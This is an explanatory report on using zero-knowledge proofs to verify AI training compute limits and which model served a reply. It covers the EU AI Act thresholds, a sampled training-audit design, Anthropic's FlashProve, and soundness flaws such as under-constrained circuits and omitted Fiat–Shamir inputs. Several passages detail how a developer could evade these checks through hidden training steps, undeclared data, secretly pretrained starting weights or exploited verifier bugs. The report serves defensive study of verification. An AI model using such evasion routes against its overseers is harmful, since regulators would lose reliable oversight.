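# Soundness flaws in cryptographic proofs about AI when the prover is a state or an AI developer

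## Claims about AI systems, and what it means to prove them

A cryptographic proof is data that one party can use to convince another that a statement is true while keeping the evidence secret. Cryptographers developed the idea in the 1980s, and much of the software that produces these proofs comes from companies that build blockchains. More recently, researchers have proposed using the same tools to check what AI developers and governments do with their computers.

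Suppose a developer has trained a language model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that make up the model) on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the run took about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations, or FLOP. The developer writes to the regulator that the run stayed below the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The regulator has only this letter to go on, because it cannot see the weights, the training data or the code, and the developer has good commercial reasons to keep them private.

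The European Union's AI Act works much like this. The European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and heavier duties follow (European Commission, *Article 51*, online edition of the law as of July 2026). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and also supplies the evidence (European Commission, *Article 52*). It may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's architecture, as long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%, according to a law firm's summary, WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A provider could therefore honestly report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that actually used slightly more than 10^25.

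To catch dishonesty, the regulator could ask for both estimates and look for a mismatch, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the Commission's research service. In the example, the hardware estimate might be 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that peak for 26 days, which also comes to 9 × 10^24. But a developer that had trained on 30 trillion tokens for 52 days could halve both numbers in its letter, and the two estimates would still match. Erben and colleagues concede that such cross-checking would not detect fraud, and that direct verification would require access to the hardware. Records from cloud companies would help, though about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and a determined developer could split a run between several clouds.

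Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before that date (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes self-reporting requirements in the EU, the US and China, and warns that they do not replace outside verification.

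### Three kinds of claim

The letter contains a claim about compute, meaning how much arithmetic went into a model. States might want to check each other's compute too. The Lowy Institute's September 2026 article *AI needs trust* gives the example of an agreement that caps the compute anyone may use to train a new model and lets every signatory verify that nobody has exceeded the cap.

Other claims concern how a developer trained a model. Under the AI Act, providers must document the design of the model and its training process, and hand over relevant parts on request. An auditor might want to know whether the documented process is the one that actually produced the weights. Between states, the equivalent would be a promise to train only with agreed code on agreed data, one of the claims that amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, thinks a US-China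 deal might need to check. (The author's group builds verification tools, so it has an interest in the answer.)

The same post gives an international example of a claim about which model is running: that the model a company serves to its users is the one that passed the agreed safety evaluations. A domestic regulator has the same problem, because a test result is worth very little if the Commission tests one set of weights and the company then serves another. Customers also have a stake, and *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) mentions the possibility that they could know exactly which model they are dealing with.

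### A proof about a Sudoku

Anna has solved a hard Sudoku, but Ben suspects that it has no solution. Anna wants to convince him that it has one without revealing hers.

Cryptographers would call Anna the *prover*, who makes the claim and produces the proof, and Ben the *verifier*, who accepts or rejects it. Her completed grid is the *witness*, the private data behind the claim. She lays 81 cards face down on the board, one per square, each with her digit on the underside. This is a *commitment*, which hides the digits from Ben and prevents Anna from changing them. The digital version uses a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. Anna mixes some random digits into her file so that nobody can guess the contents, then publishes the fingerprint. After that, she cannot in practice produce a different file with the same fingerprint.

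Ben now picks one of 28 checks at random: one of the nine rows, nine columns or nine boxes, or the clues printed in the puzzle. If he picks a row, he gathers its nine cards, shuffles them face down and turns them over. He should see each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. If he picks the clues, he turns over only the cards on those squares and compares them with the printed digits. Then Anna lays out all her cards again and Ben picks again at random.

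If Anna has a solution, she passes every round, a property called *completeness*. The proof is also *zero knowledge* because Ben learns nothing except that her claim is true. He sees only the digits 1 to 9 in random order, or clues he could already read.

If the puzzle has no solution, any 81 cards Anna puts down must fail at least one of the 28 checks, so Ben has at least a 1 in 28 chance of picking a check that fails in each round. Her chance of surviving k rounds is at most (27/28)^k, which is 2.6% after 100 rounds and about one in a million after 380. The proof has *soundness* because a prover with a false claim fails except with negligible probability. That remaining probability is the *soundness error*. Ben knows how big it is and can make it as small as he likes by running more rounds.

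A *soundness flaw* is a mistake in the design or the code that lets a prover who knows of it prove false claims at will. A *false proof* is a proof of a false claim that the verifier accepts. Suppose Ben forgot to put the nine boxes on his list. Anna could then lay out a grid with correct rows, columns and clues but wrong boxes and pass every round, however many he played, even though Ben's calculation would still give one in a million.

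### From a puzzle to a training run

For a computer program, the rules of the puzzle become equations. If the program multiplies a by b and stores the result as c, then a × b − c = 0. If s is a switch that must be either off (0) or on (1), then s × (s − 1) = 0, since only 0 and 1 satisfy that equation. Each equation is a *constraint*, and enough constraints can describe a whole computation. The witness is now the list of all the values in the computation: weights, data and every intermediate result. To prove a claim about a program, the developer shows that it holds a list of values that satisfies all the constraints and matches the fingerprint it published earlier.

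Ben's method would work badly here, because random spot checks would almost never find one broken constraint among a billion, and checking all of them would take about as long as running the program. Many modern systems use algebra instead. The prover encodes the witness in polynomials (expressions such as 3x² + 5x + 1), arranged so that the constraints all hold only if two particular polynomials are identical. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. So if the verifier compares them at one point chosen at random from p possible ones, a false witness passes with a probability of at most d/p. For a degree of one billion and p of about 2^128, that is roughly 3 in 10^30.

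*Succinct* proofs range from a few hundred bytes to hundreds of kilobytes, and an ordinary laptop can check one in a fraction of a second even if the original computation took days. Producing the proof takes far more work than the computation itself. The proof's guarantee also assumes that the prover cannot break the underlying cryptography, for instance by finding two files with the same hash.

Ben had to be in the room to ask his random questions. In the Fiat–Shamir method, published in 1986, the prover instead generates the verifier's questions by feeding everything it has committed to so far into a hash function. Any change to the commitments changes the questions unpredictably, so the prover cannot prepare its answers first. Anyone can check the finished proof later without talking to the prover. However, a prover working alone can retry in private as often as it likes, so a one-in-a-million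 chance of a false proof passing on each try is much too high. Designers tend to aim for about one in 2^100.

Writing constraints by hand for each new program is slow, and it is easy to leave one out. A *zkVM* (zero-knowledge virtual machine) is a general proof system that proves a program ran correctly and gave a stated output. Its designers write the constraints once, for the basic instructions of a simple processor, and the system can then handle any program compiled for that processor. Our regulator and developer could agree on a short program that reads training records and adds up the operations. The developer would run it in a zkVM, on records the regulator never sees, and send the regulator the total with a proof.

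The records still have to be real. If the developer committed to invented ones, the program would add them up correctly and the proof would be valid. The proof also wouldn't reveal a second model trained on another cluster if the developer committed to no records of it. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a separate problem from under-reported ones, with separate remedies such as keeping a map of large computing clusters. For declared runs, Harack suggests hardware that generates the commitments during the computation, in a way the verifier has reason to trust, so that the prover cannot make up the records afterwards.

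Confidential computing, a more mature alternative to cryptographic proofs, uses special features of a chip to run agreed code on secret data. Harack describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one of them. He thinks this is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against the United States or China. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research workshop, gives some reasons for caution, including that users have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer and that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is limited. That limit matters a good deal when the suspected cheat has the machine in its own building. Most of the appeal of a zero-knowledge proof for this purpose is that it does not require trust in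 the prover's hardware, but it does require a proof system with no soundness flaw.

### The position in late 2026

No treaty uses such proofs. Governments now talk about international agreements on AI, but those reached so far by the US and China, the two leading AI powers, would give a verifier little to check. After a September summit in Washington, the two countries said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). By mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. Neither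 side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

Some of the pressure for more comes from inside the industry. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, has since recommended that the US use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

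*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, is the fullest joint treatment so far. It examines past cooperation between the two countries and how a broad goal of AI governance can become a concrete, checkable claim. It then discusses three complementary approaches to checking such a claim: verification based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. Shih, Song and colleagues see room for cooperation on risks that cross borders, but they caution that the mechanisms differ in maturity and that practical arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

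Baker (2025) found in a RAND study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, that states could not confidently verify rules on large-scale AI without significant progress on a list of open research problems. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that if states agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check on each other with inspectors and satellites.

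Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research center, is more optimistic about cryptographic proofs. It holds that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data. This is right as mathematics, but producing such a proof for a computation of 10^25 operations is much harder. The system design in MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* reflects this difficulty. Its default is to examine evidence on machines cut off from any network, with zero-knowledge proofs as a plan B "if and when they mature".

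## How proofs of training and of model outputs would work

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes several kinds of existing proof systems for AI. Some prove that a committed model produced a given output. Others prove that a developer carried out each step of training on the data and weights it committed to. Still others prove a single property of the training, for instance that the finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs an auditor picked. Proving a score takes the same amount of computation however long the training took, but a regulator cannot learn from the proof how much compute went into the model.

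To check compliance with a compute limit, the regulator needs a proof about the training itself. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) gives a detailed design for such a proof, but nobody has built it. Proofs of outputs are further along, and Anthropic released a working prototype called FlashProve in November.

### Commitments before and during training

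A training run consists of many thousands of steps. In each step, the chips (GPUs) run a batch of text through the model's layers (the *forward pass*), work backwards to find how each weight should change to improve the predictions (the *backward pass*), and then update the weights.

In the June design, the developer first writes a specification, a machine-readable description of one complete training step. It lists the operations in each layer, the order in which the chips add numbers up, and the rule for drawing batches from the data. The developer then publishes a commitment to the specification, the dataset and the starting weights w₀:

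h = H( H(specification) ‖ root(dataset) ‖ root(w₀) )

Here H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. The roots come from *Merkle trees*. To build one, the developer hashes every piece of the dataset, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one fingerprint, the root, is left. The developer can later show that a piece belongs under the root by supplying one neighboring fingerprint for each level of the tree, which is only 30 fingerprints for a billion pieces.

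So far the developer has only committed to a plan. To tie the plan to real hardware, the verifier picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer then has to run one full training step on them, starting from w₀, and prove that the step followed the specification. Since the verifier picks the examples after seeing the commitment, the developer can't prepare this step in advance.

Once training begins, the GPUs also compute Merkle roots for six tables of intermediate numbers in every layer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model from Meta with 126 layers, which produces 756 Merkle roots per step. These go into a hash chain, in which every entry includes the hash of the previous one, so nobody can change or insert a step without changing every entry after it.

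A developer could still invent these numbers, so the verifier attaches network taps to the cables between servers. Servers constantly exchange partial results during training, and the taps independently fingerprint that traffic. The developer must later show that the numbers it committed to are the ones that crossed the cables. The scheme is stronger when the verifier owns the taps. Programmable network cards can be used instead and are easier to deploy, but they give less protection against an adversary that can tamper with their software or supply chain.

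### The audit

The verifier also commits to a random seed before training starts, by publishing the seed's fingerprint. At the end of the run, it signs the last entry of the hash chain so that the developer can't change the record afterward, and then reveals the seed. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer must prove. A developer who knew it earlier could limit its cheating to parts the verifier would not check.

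Suppose the seed selects step 41,207 and a matrix multiplication in layer 60. The developer loads the weights it stored at that step, runs the step again on its GPUs, and gives the resulting numbers to a zkVM as private inputs. Inside the zkVM runs a public program, the *proof checker*. Repeating the whole step there would be far too slow, so the checker handles each sampled number as follows:

1. It checks that the number, and the inputs and weights that went into it, belong under the Merkle roots the developer published during training.
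2. It recalculates that one number and compares.
3. If the number also crossed the network, it checks it against the tap's fingerprint.

Recalculating one number in this model typically means multiplying 16,384 pairs of numbers and adding the results. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect each multiplication and addition to take about 90 constraints, so recalculating one sampled number would take about 1.5 million constraints.

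It takes 90 because the constraints have to reproduce the rounding. GPUs work with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Earlier proof systems avoided the problem by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different calculation from the one the chips had done. The June design would check the chips' actual results down to the last bit, using eight specialized sets of constraints called *precompiles*. This works only if the same step gives the same bits every time, so the developer has to force its GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order.

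The system would then fold the separate proofs into one of about 200 kilobytes, which a laptop could check in milliseconds.

### The compute counter

To enforce a limit, each step proof also carries a public running total:

F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ limit

F(t) is the compute used up to step t, and F_step(t) is the compute for that step. The model in the regulator's letter has 100 billion parameters and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. If each step uses 15 million tokens, one step takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^7 = 9 × 10^18 FLOP, and the run's million steps take 9 × 10^24. A limit of 10^25 allows 1,111,111 steps. At the next step the constraint fails, and the developer cannot produce a valid proof.

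F_step comes from the specification, not from a measurement of the hardware, so the counter is right only if the specification describes what the chips did. The developer also makes step proofs only for the steps that the seed selects. The limit therefore depends on the verifier catching a run that was bigger than declared, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe ways to hide one.

The developer who secretly trained on 30 trillion tokens needs two million steps. If it leaves half of them out of the hash chain, the taps will have recorded two million rounds of traffic for one million declared steps, and the verifier can detect this by comparing the two counts. If it instead slips in text from outside the committed dataset, half of the steps will contain undeclared text. Each random check of a step's input then has a 1 in 2 chance of finding some, so seven checks find it with a probability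 of 1 − (1/2)^7, or about 99%. Hiding only 10% extra data takes 49 checks to catch with the same confidence. If the model has wider layers than declared, the verifier detects this as soon as the developer has to open its weights, because the Merkle tree has the wrong shape. Extra layers break the link between the declared layers and the backward pass, and they add traffic.

A compute limit is therefore fairly cheap to check. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run. In the worst case, they estimate, a general audit might need 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs, which would cost $7 million to $14 million.

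### How much a sample can miss

If a developer has falsified a fraction f of the numbers in a table and the verifier checks k of them at random, the developer escapes with probability (1 − f)^k. The design uses k = 4,605. One of the matrix multiplications in Llama 3.1 405B produces a table of 2,048 × 16,384 numbers, about 33.6 million, and for that table the formula gives:

| Share falsified | Numbers falsified | Chance of escaping 4,605 checks |
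|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 336,000 | about 10^−20 |
| 0.1% | about 33,600 | 1% |
| 0.01% | about 3,360 | 63% |
| a single number | 1 | 99.99% |

The 10^−20 figure, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote several times, holds for changes to at least 1% of the numbers. For the same protection against changes to 0.01% of them, the verifier would need about 460,000 checks, and the proof would require a hundred times the resources.

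The same arithmetic applies to steps. If the verifier samples 1,000 steps and the developer has tampered with 1% of them, the developer escapes detection with probability 0.99^1000, about 1 in 23,000. If it has tampered with a single step out of 100,000, it escapes 99% of the time. A soundness error of 1 in 23,000 is far larger than the 1 in 2^100 that designers of proof systems tend to aim for. It's more tolerable here because the verifier's seed picks the sample, so the developer cannot retry in private.

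How much this matters depends on the claim. Anyone hiding half of a training run has to falsify a lot of the record, but someone who promised to train only on agreed data might get what they want from far fewer changes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the smallest change worth making as an open problem. They also expect chips to silently corrupt numbers 100 to 1,000 times in a run of this size, and a careful cheater could make its changes look like such errors.

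The verifier can calculate these risks and reduce them by checking more numbers. The formula for the total soundness error also includes a term for the zkVM. That term is tiny as long as the zkVM has no soundness flaw, but if it has one, checking more numbers does not help.

### What the researchers measured and what they estimated

The protocol would slow training by about 2 to 10%, adding $2 million to $10 million to the cost of a $100 million run. Most of the slowdown comes from forcing the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured this part by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs with and without the fixed order. Training with the fixed order was 1.6% slower on texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% slower at 4,096 and 8.2% slower at 8,192.

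They estimate the rest. They put the fingerprinting at 0.5 to 1.5%, assuming optimized code, and extrapolate their measurements from eight GPUs to a model that Meta trained on 16,384. Large runs often split single layers across the GPUs in a server. In their tests of that arrangement, the fixed-order settings reduced communication speed by 64 to 89%. They think custom software could fix this.

Their storage estimate is small because it counts only the weights from the last 100 steps, which take up 81 terabytes. But a seed revealed at the end of the run can select any step. The developer would need 81 petabytes to keep the weights from every step of a 100,000-step run, unless it could recreate old steps exactly from occasional checkpoints. It could also divide the run into short windows with a separate seed for each, though the published error bound doesn't apply to that version.

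The cost estimates are based on a GPU handling a million constraints a second, which may be optimistic. At that speed, proving one full step (with sampled numbers in every layer) would take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The suggested mix of 10 such proofs and 10,600 smaller ones would cost about $326,000.

They estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away, and they list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic, and their first target is a model with only one million parameters. If such a proof were impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Another problem is that the software that moves numbers between GPUs has no stable public format, so there is no reliable way yet to match the traffic on a cable with the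 numbers in a commitment.

The design also covers only the first and largest phase of training, and only for *dense* models, which use all their weights for every token. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use a small part of their weights for each token. The protocol would need to be extended to cover these models, reinforcement learning (training on the model's own attempts at tasks), and training runs spread over several data centers.

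### The dispute over feasibility

Three years earlier, the researcher Yonadav Shavit had dismissed the idea for large models, writing in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that such proof techniques "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" such as long training runs. Baker was also pessimistic in 2025. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the RAND study put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training and warned that the developer would have to reveal its model's architecture.

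The systems available at the time supported this view. zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. VeriLoRA took about 250 seconds to prove one step of a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small add-on to the model. A frontier training run has millions of forward and backward passes on a model many times larger.

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) explains that most proofs of training cannot hide the training procedure, because it is part of the public program that checks the proof. The June design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues handles this well by using one general proof checker for all models and giving it the specification as a private input. The verifier sees only the specification's hash. The verifier could still work out the number of layers and the rough size of the model,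 but regulators would usually know these anyway.

Most of the cost reduction they claim comes from proving less. They attribute the old estimates to the old methods and say that their own overhead is about five orders of magnitude lower. By their own figures, however, checking every multiplication in one training step would take 5.5 × 10^18 constraints, while checking the sample takes 2.6 × 10^13. Even with sampling inside each step, full-step proofs for all 100,000 steps would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training.

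Shavit and Baker were right about proofs of an entire training run, and by these numbers they still are. But a random audit now looks feasible in theory, and it may be all a verifier needs to check a compute limit. The 36-month estimate is harder to believe because no one has yet proved a backward pass.

### FlashProve, step by step

Proving a model's output takes less work than proving its training because there is no backward pass, the weights stay the same, and a reply is short compared with a training run. Developers also have their own reasons to want such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that they can reveal whether an insider or an intruder has tampered with a model in use, and notes that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype.

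Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the result, which the company developed with researchers at EPFL, MIT and elsewhere. The paper starts with the problem that a user cannot tell which model wrote a reply. For example, a routing service might have substituted a cheaper one.

The company first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests, according to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Each user downloads 6.5 megabytes of commitment data once. The company answers requests as usual and makes the proofs afterwards, in batches. A model has to write its reply one token at a time, but the prover already has the finished text, so it can process all the tokens together. For each request, it produces a proof that the committed weights generated those tokens, using hash functions to make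 the proof non-interactive. The user checks this proof on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. The prover's work depends on the active parameters rather than the total, which greatly reduces it. On one H100 GPU with a batch of 24 requests, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second, compared with 17 for a single request. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 seconds to check. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that an older system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from Maverick. FlashProve proves the same number in about nine seconds with a full batch.

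Proving a reply still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as generating it, so a company that proved every reply would need dozens of extra GPUs for each one that serves customers. Proving one reply in a thousand would add only 7 to 10% to its GPU time. A regulator might not need many proofs. Suppose a company uses an unapproved model for 1% of its replies. If it first commits to a log of all its replies, and the regulator then demands proofs for 459 of them chosen at random, the chance that all 459 came from the approved model is 0.99^459, or about 1%. Checking them would take a bit over two hours on one computer.

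For now, FlashProve cannot handle requests longer than 1,024 tokens, which rules out long documents and most work by AI agents. Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress". It includes machine-checked proofs of the protocol's security, but Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formally checked protocol and the running code match, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

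The approach does address the case where a company has one model tested and serves customers another. The evaluator asks for proofs during its tests and records the fingerprint of the model's weights. If customers later receive replies with valid proofs for the same fingerprint, those replies came from the tested model.

### What the verifier has to trust

The *trusted base* of a proof system is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to mean what it says. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that theirs comes down to the public proof checker, the precompiles and the soundness of the zkVM. Their appendices show that the verifier relies on more than that. For the training protocol, the list is:

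- the proof checker, including the rule that turns the seed into a sample;
- the constraints in the eight precompiles, which must match the arithmetic of the particular GPU, down to its rounding and the order in which it adds;
- the zkVM, including the part that folds many proofs into one;
- the hash functions, and the signature that freezes the record;
- the secrecy of the verifier's seed until that moment;
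- the network taps and the secret key they use, which in the basic design the developer's side holds as well. The security analysis does not cover a tap that someone has compromised or that works with the developer.

FlashProve has a shorter list, with no taps and no hardware belonging to the company:

- the program that checks the proofs;
- the design of the proof system, including its description of how the model computes a reply;
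- the hash functions;
- the publication of the fingerprint, since the evaluator and the customers must all have the same one.

The program that makes the proofs is on neither list. If the checking is sound, it rejects a false claim no matter what software the prover used, although a bug in that software could still leak secrets.

Even if everything in the trusted base is correct, a valid proof leaves several questions open:

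- Undeclared computation. A second model trained on a cluster without taps would still go unnoticed, and Baker treats the search for such runs as a separate task. The taps also miss traffic between GPUs inside the same server.
- The origin of the starting weights. The counter begins at zero with w₀, whatever w₀ is. A developer could train a model in secret, commit to the result as its starting weights, and declare only the compute it used after that. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this problem to a future version.
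- The path from training to use. Developers usually train a model further after the first phase and often compress the weights before they serve it. Anthropic's tests used a compressed version of Maverick. A verifier who wanted to follow one model all the way through would need more proofs to connect the weights at the end of training with the weights in use.
- Replies without a proof. A company can serve one model with proofs and another without them.
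- Whether the rule is a good one. Baker points out that a developer can provably stay below a compute limit without anyone knowing whether the limit reduces the risk it was meant to address.

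## How one missing rule lets a false claim be proved

### A compute limit of 63

Suppose an agreement limits training to 63 units of compute. A developer wants to prove that its total, F, is at most 63 without revealing F. The constraints force F to equal the sum of the records the developer committed to, so the developer cannot pick a lower number. The proof also needs a constraint that enforces F ≤ 63.

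Constraints are equations, so they can't directly state that one number is at most another. Proof systems also calculate with a finite set of numbers that wraps around like the hours on a clock. In this example the numbers run from 0 to 100 (arithmetic modulo 101), so 100 + 1 = 0, and −7 is the same number as 94. Requiring that 63 − F not be negative would be useless, because nothing distinguishes a negative number from a large positive one.

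The usual solution is to make the developer write 63 − F in binary, with six digits:

b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + 8b₃ + 16b₄ + 32b₅ = 63 − F

A second rule, b(1 − b) = 0, forces each digit b to be 0 or 1. Six such digits can make any whole number from 0 to 63 and nothing larger.

If the true total is 50, the developer has to write 13 in six binary digits. It can do this as 8 + 4 + 1, so the verifier accepts the proof. If the true total is 70, the developer has to write −7, which is 94 modulo 101. Six binary digits can only represent numbers up to 63, so the developer has no valid witness and the verifier rejects the claim. Every total from 64 to 100 fails for the same reason.

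If the designers leave out the rule on digits, the developer can enter 94 as the first "digit" and 0 for the other five. The sum is 94, so the equation holds and the verifier accepts the claim that F is at most 63. The verifier never sees the 94 because the digits are part of the witness, which the proof hides.

| True total | 63 − F, modulo 101 | Digits entered, b₅ to b₀ | With the digit rule | Without it |
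|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | accepted | accepted |
| 70 | 94 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 94 | rejected | accepted |

A set of constraints that omits a necessary rule like this is an *under-constrained circuit*. Even if only b₅ lacks the rule, the developer can still prove the false claim by entering 85 for that digit, because 32 × 85 = 2,720, which is also 94 modulo 101.

The digit rule doesn't help if the total has wrapped around. A run of 110 units counts as 9, and 63 − 9 = 54 fits into six digits. The designers therefore need another rule to keep the sum below 101. In some zkVMs, which calculate modulo a prime near 2^31, a real compute counter would wrap around long before it reached the EU's threshold of 10^25, or about 2^83. The designers would have to split the counter into several pieces and limit the size of each one.

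Both mistakes occur in real systems. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of six zkVMs. One lacked the 0-or-1 rule for a certain switch, and its counter for ordering memory accesses could wrap around. The paper also describes an older flaw in another zkVM, whose constraints split a 12-bit number into a lower piece of eight bits and an upper piece of four. No rule limited the upper piece to four bits, so a prover could turn 4,095 into 8,191.

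A negative number that passed as a positive one also led to a theft in September 2026. Liquid, a payment network attached to Bitcoin, hides the amounts in its transactions and uses cryptography to check that they balance. In an example from *liquid hack* (Narula, 2026), someone spends 10 coins and creates two outputs, 4,010 and −4,000, which add up to 10, then abandons the negative one. Liquid had a rule against negative amounts, but the check was slow, so the software stored earlier results. A mistake in that store let hackers get around the rule. They withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth some $320 million, and later returned 3,400.

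### Why repeating the proof doesn't help

The verifier's random check is just as strong when a rule is missing, but it covers only the rules that remain. A false witness normally fails because the two polynomials that the verifier compares differ almost everywhere. Without the digit rule, a witness that contains 94 satisfies every remaining equation, so the two polynomials are identical and agree at whatever point the verifier picks.

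Repetition reduces the soundness error, as it did in Ben's game. If a cheating prover passes one run with probability e, it passes r independent runs with probability e^r. But a prover that knows of a soundness flaw passes each run with probability 1, so more runs don't make it any more likely to be caught.

If q is the probability that the prover knows of a flaw, a cheating prover gets a false claim accepted with probability

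q + (1 − q)e^r

For q = 1% and e = 1/1000, this is 1.1% after one run and just over 1% after three. More runs will never bring it below 1%.

Developers of proof systems often advertise "128-bit security", which means that the best known attack would take about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) attempts. They calculate this figure from the size of the number set and the strength of the hash function, assuming that the constraints are complete and the code follows the design. The calculation doesn't test that assumption. In the toy example, the designers could replace 101 with a 128-bit prime p and make the soundness error tiny. But −7 would then become p − 7, which would still fit into an unrestricted digit, as 94 did.

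### Questions drawn too early

Even when the constraints are complete, a prover can cheat if it learns the verifier's questions before it has to fix its answers. Ben's Sudoku test would be worthless if he told Anna which row he would turn over before she laid down the cards.

The Fiat–Shamir method, in which a hash supplies the questions, prevents this only if every value that affects a check goes into the hash first. Suppose a proof contains a claimed total T and a bookkeeping value V, and the verifier checks that 7V + 3T = 50, again modulo 101, where the multipliers 7 and 3 come from the hash. If T is the true total, 70, and V is 6, the left side is 252, which is 50 modulo 101, so the check passes.

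The developer would rather claim that T is 40. If T and V go into the hash, changing either one produces new multipliers, and each attempt has only about a 1 in 101 chance of succeeding. If the designers forgot to include them, the multipliers stay at 7 and 3, and the developer can solve the equation to get V = 91, since 7 × 91 + 3 × 40 = 757, which is again 50 modulo 101.

*Unfaithful claims*, by Sheoran and Wik of the security firm OtterSec, reports this kind of flaw in six proof systems. The hash left out the public claim itself, such as a program's inputs and outputs, in some systems and subtotals that the prover supplied in others. Real attacks may require solving several equations at once, but the method is the same.

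| System | Reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Jolt | September 2025 | 3 October 2025 |
| Nexus | October 2025 | 24 October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | October 2025 | 31 October 2025 |
| Binius64 | December 2025 | 29 December 2025 |
| Expander | November 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Ceno | November 2025 | 5 March 2026 |

Four of the teams responded within a week, while Expander's took about three months and Ceno's about four. Each fix needed only one or two lines of code. To demonstrate the problem, Sheoran and Wik invited readers to attack vulnerable copies of Jolt and Nexus by proving that they knew positive whole numbers satisfying a³ + b³ = c³, even though no such numbers exist.

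Binius64 shows how little a 128-bit figure can mean. It calculates with a set of 2^128 numbers, so each of its equations amounts to 128 conditions on individual bits. The public inputs and outputs it left out of the hash can easily run to hundreds of bits. With 512 such bits, at least 2^384 combinations would satisfy the same equation, and a prover could find one by ordinary linear algebra.

Sheoran and Wik give four reasons why separate teams made the same mistake. Academic papers usually describe a live conversation between prover and verifier, in which messages arrive in a fixed order, and leave programmers to decide what to hash. Modern systems have layers, and the people who write one layer assume that another handles the hashing. Hashing also takes time, so engineers are tempted to leave out values that seem harmless. Finally, ordinary tests run an honest prover, which does not exploit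 the gap.

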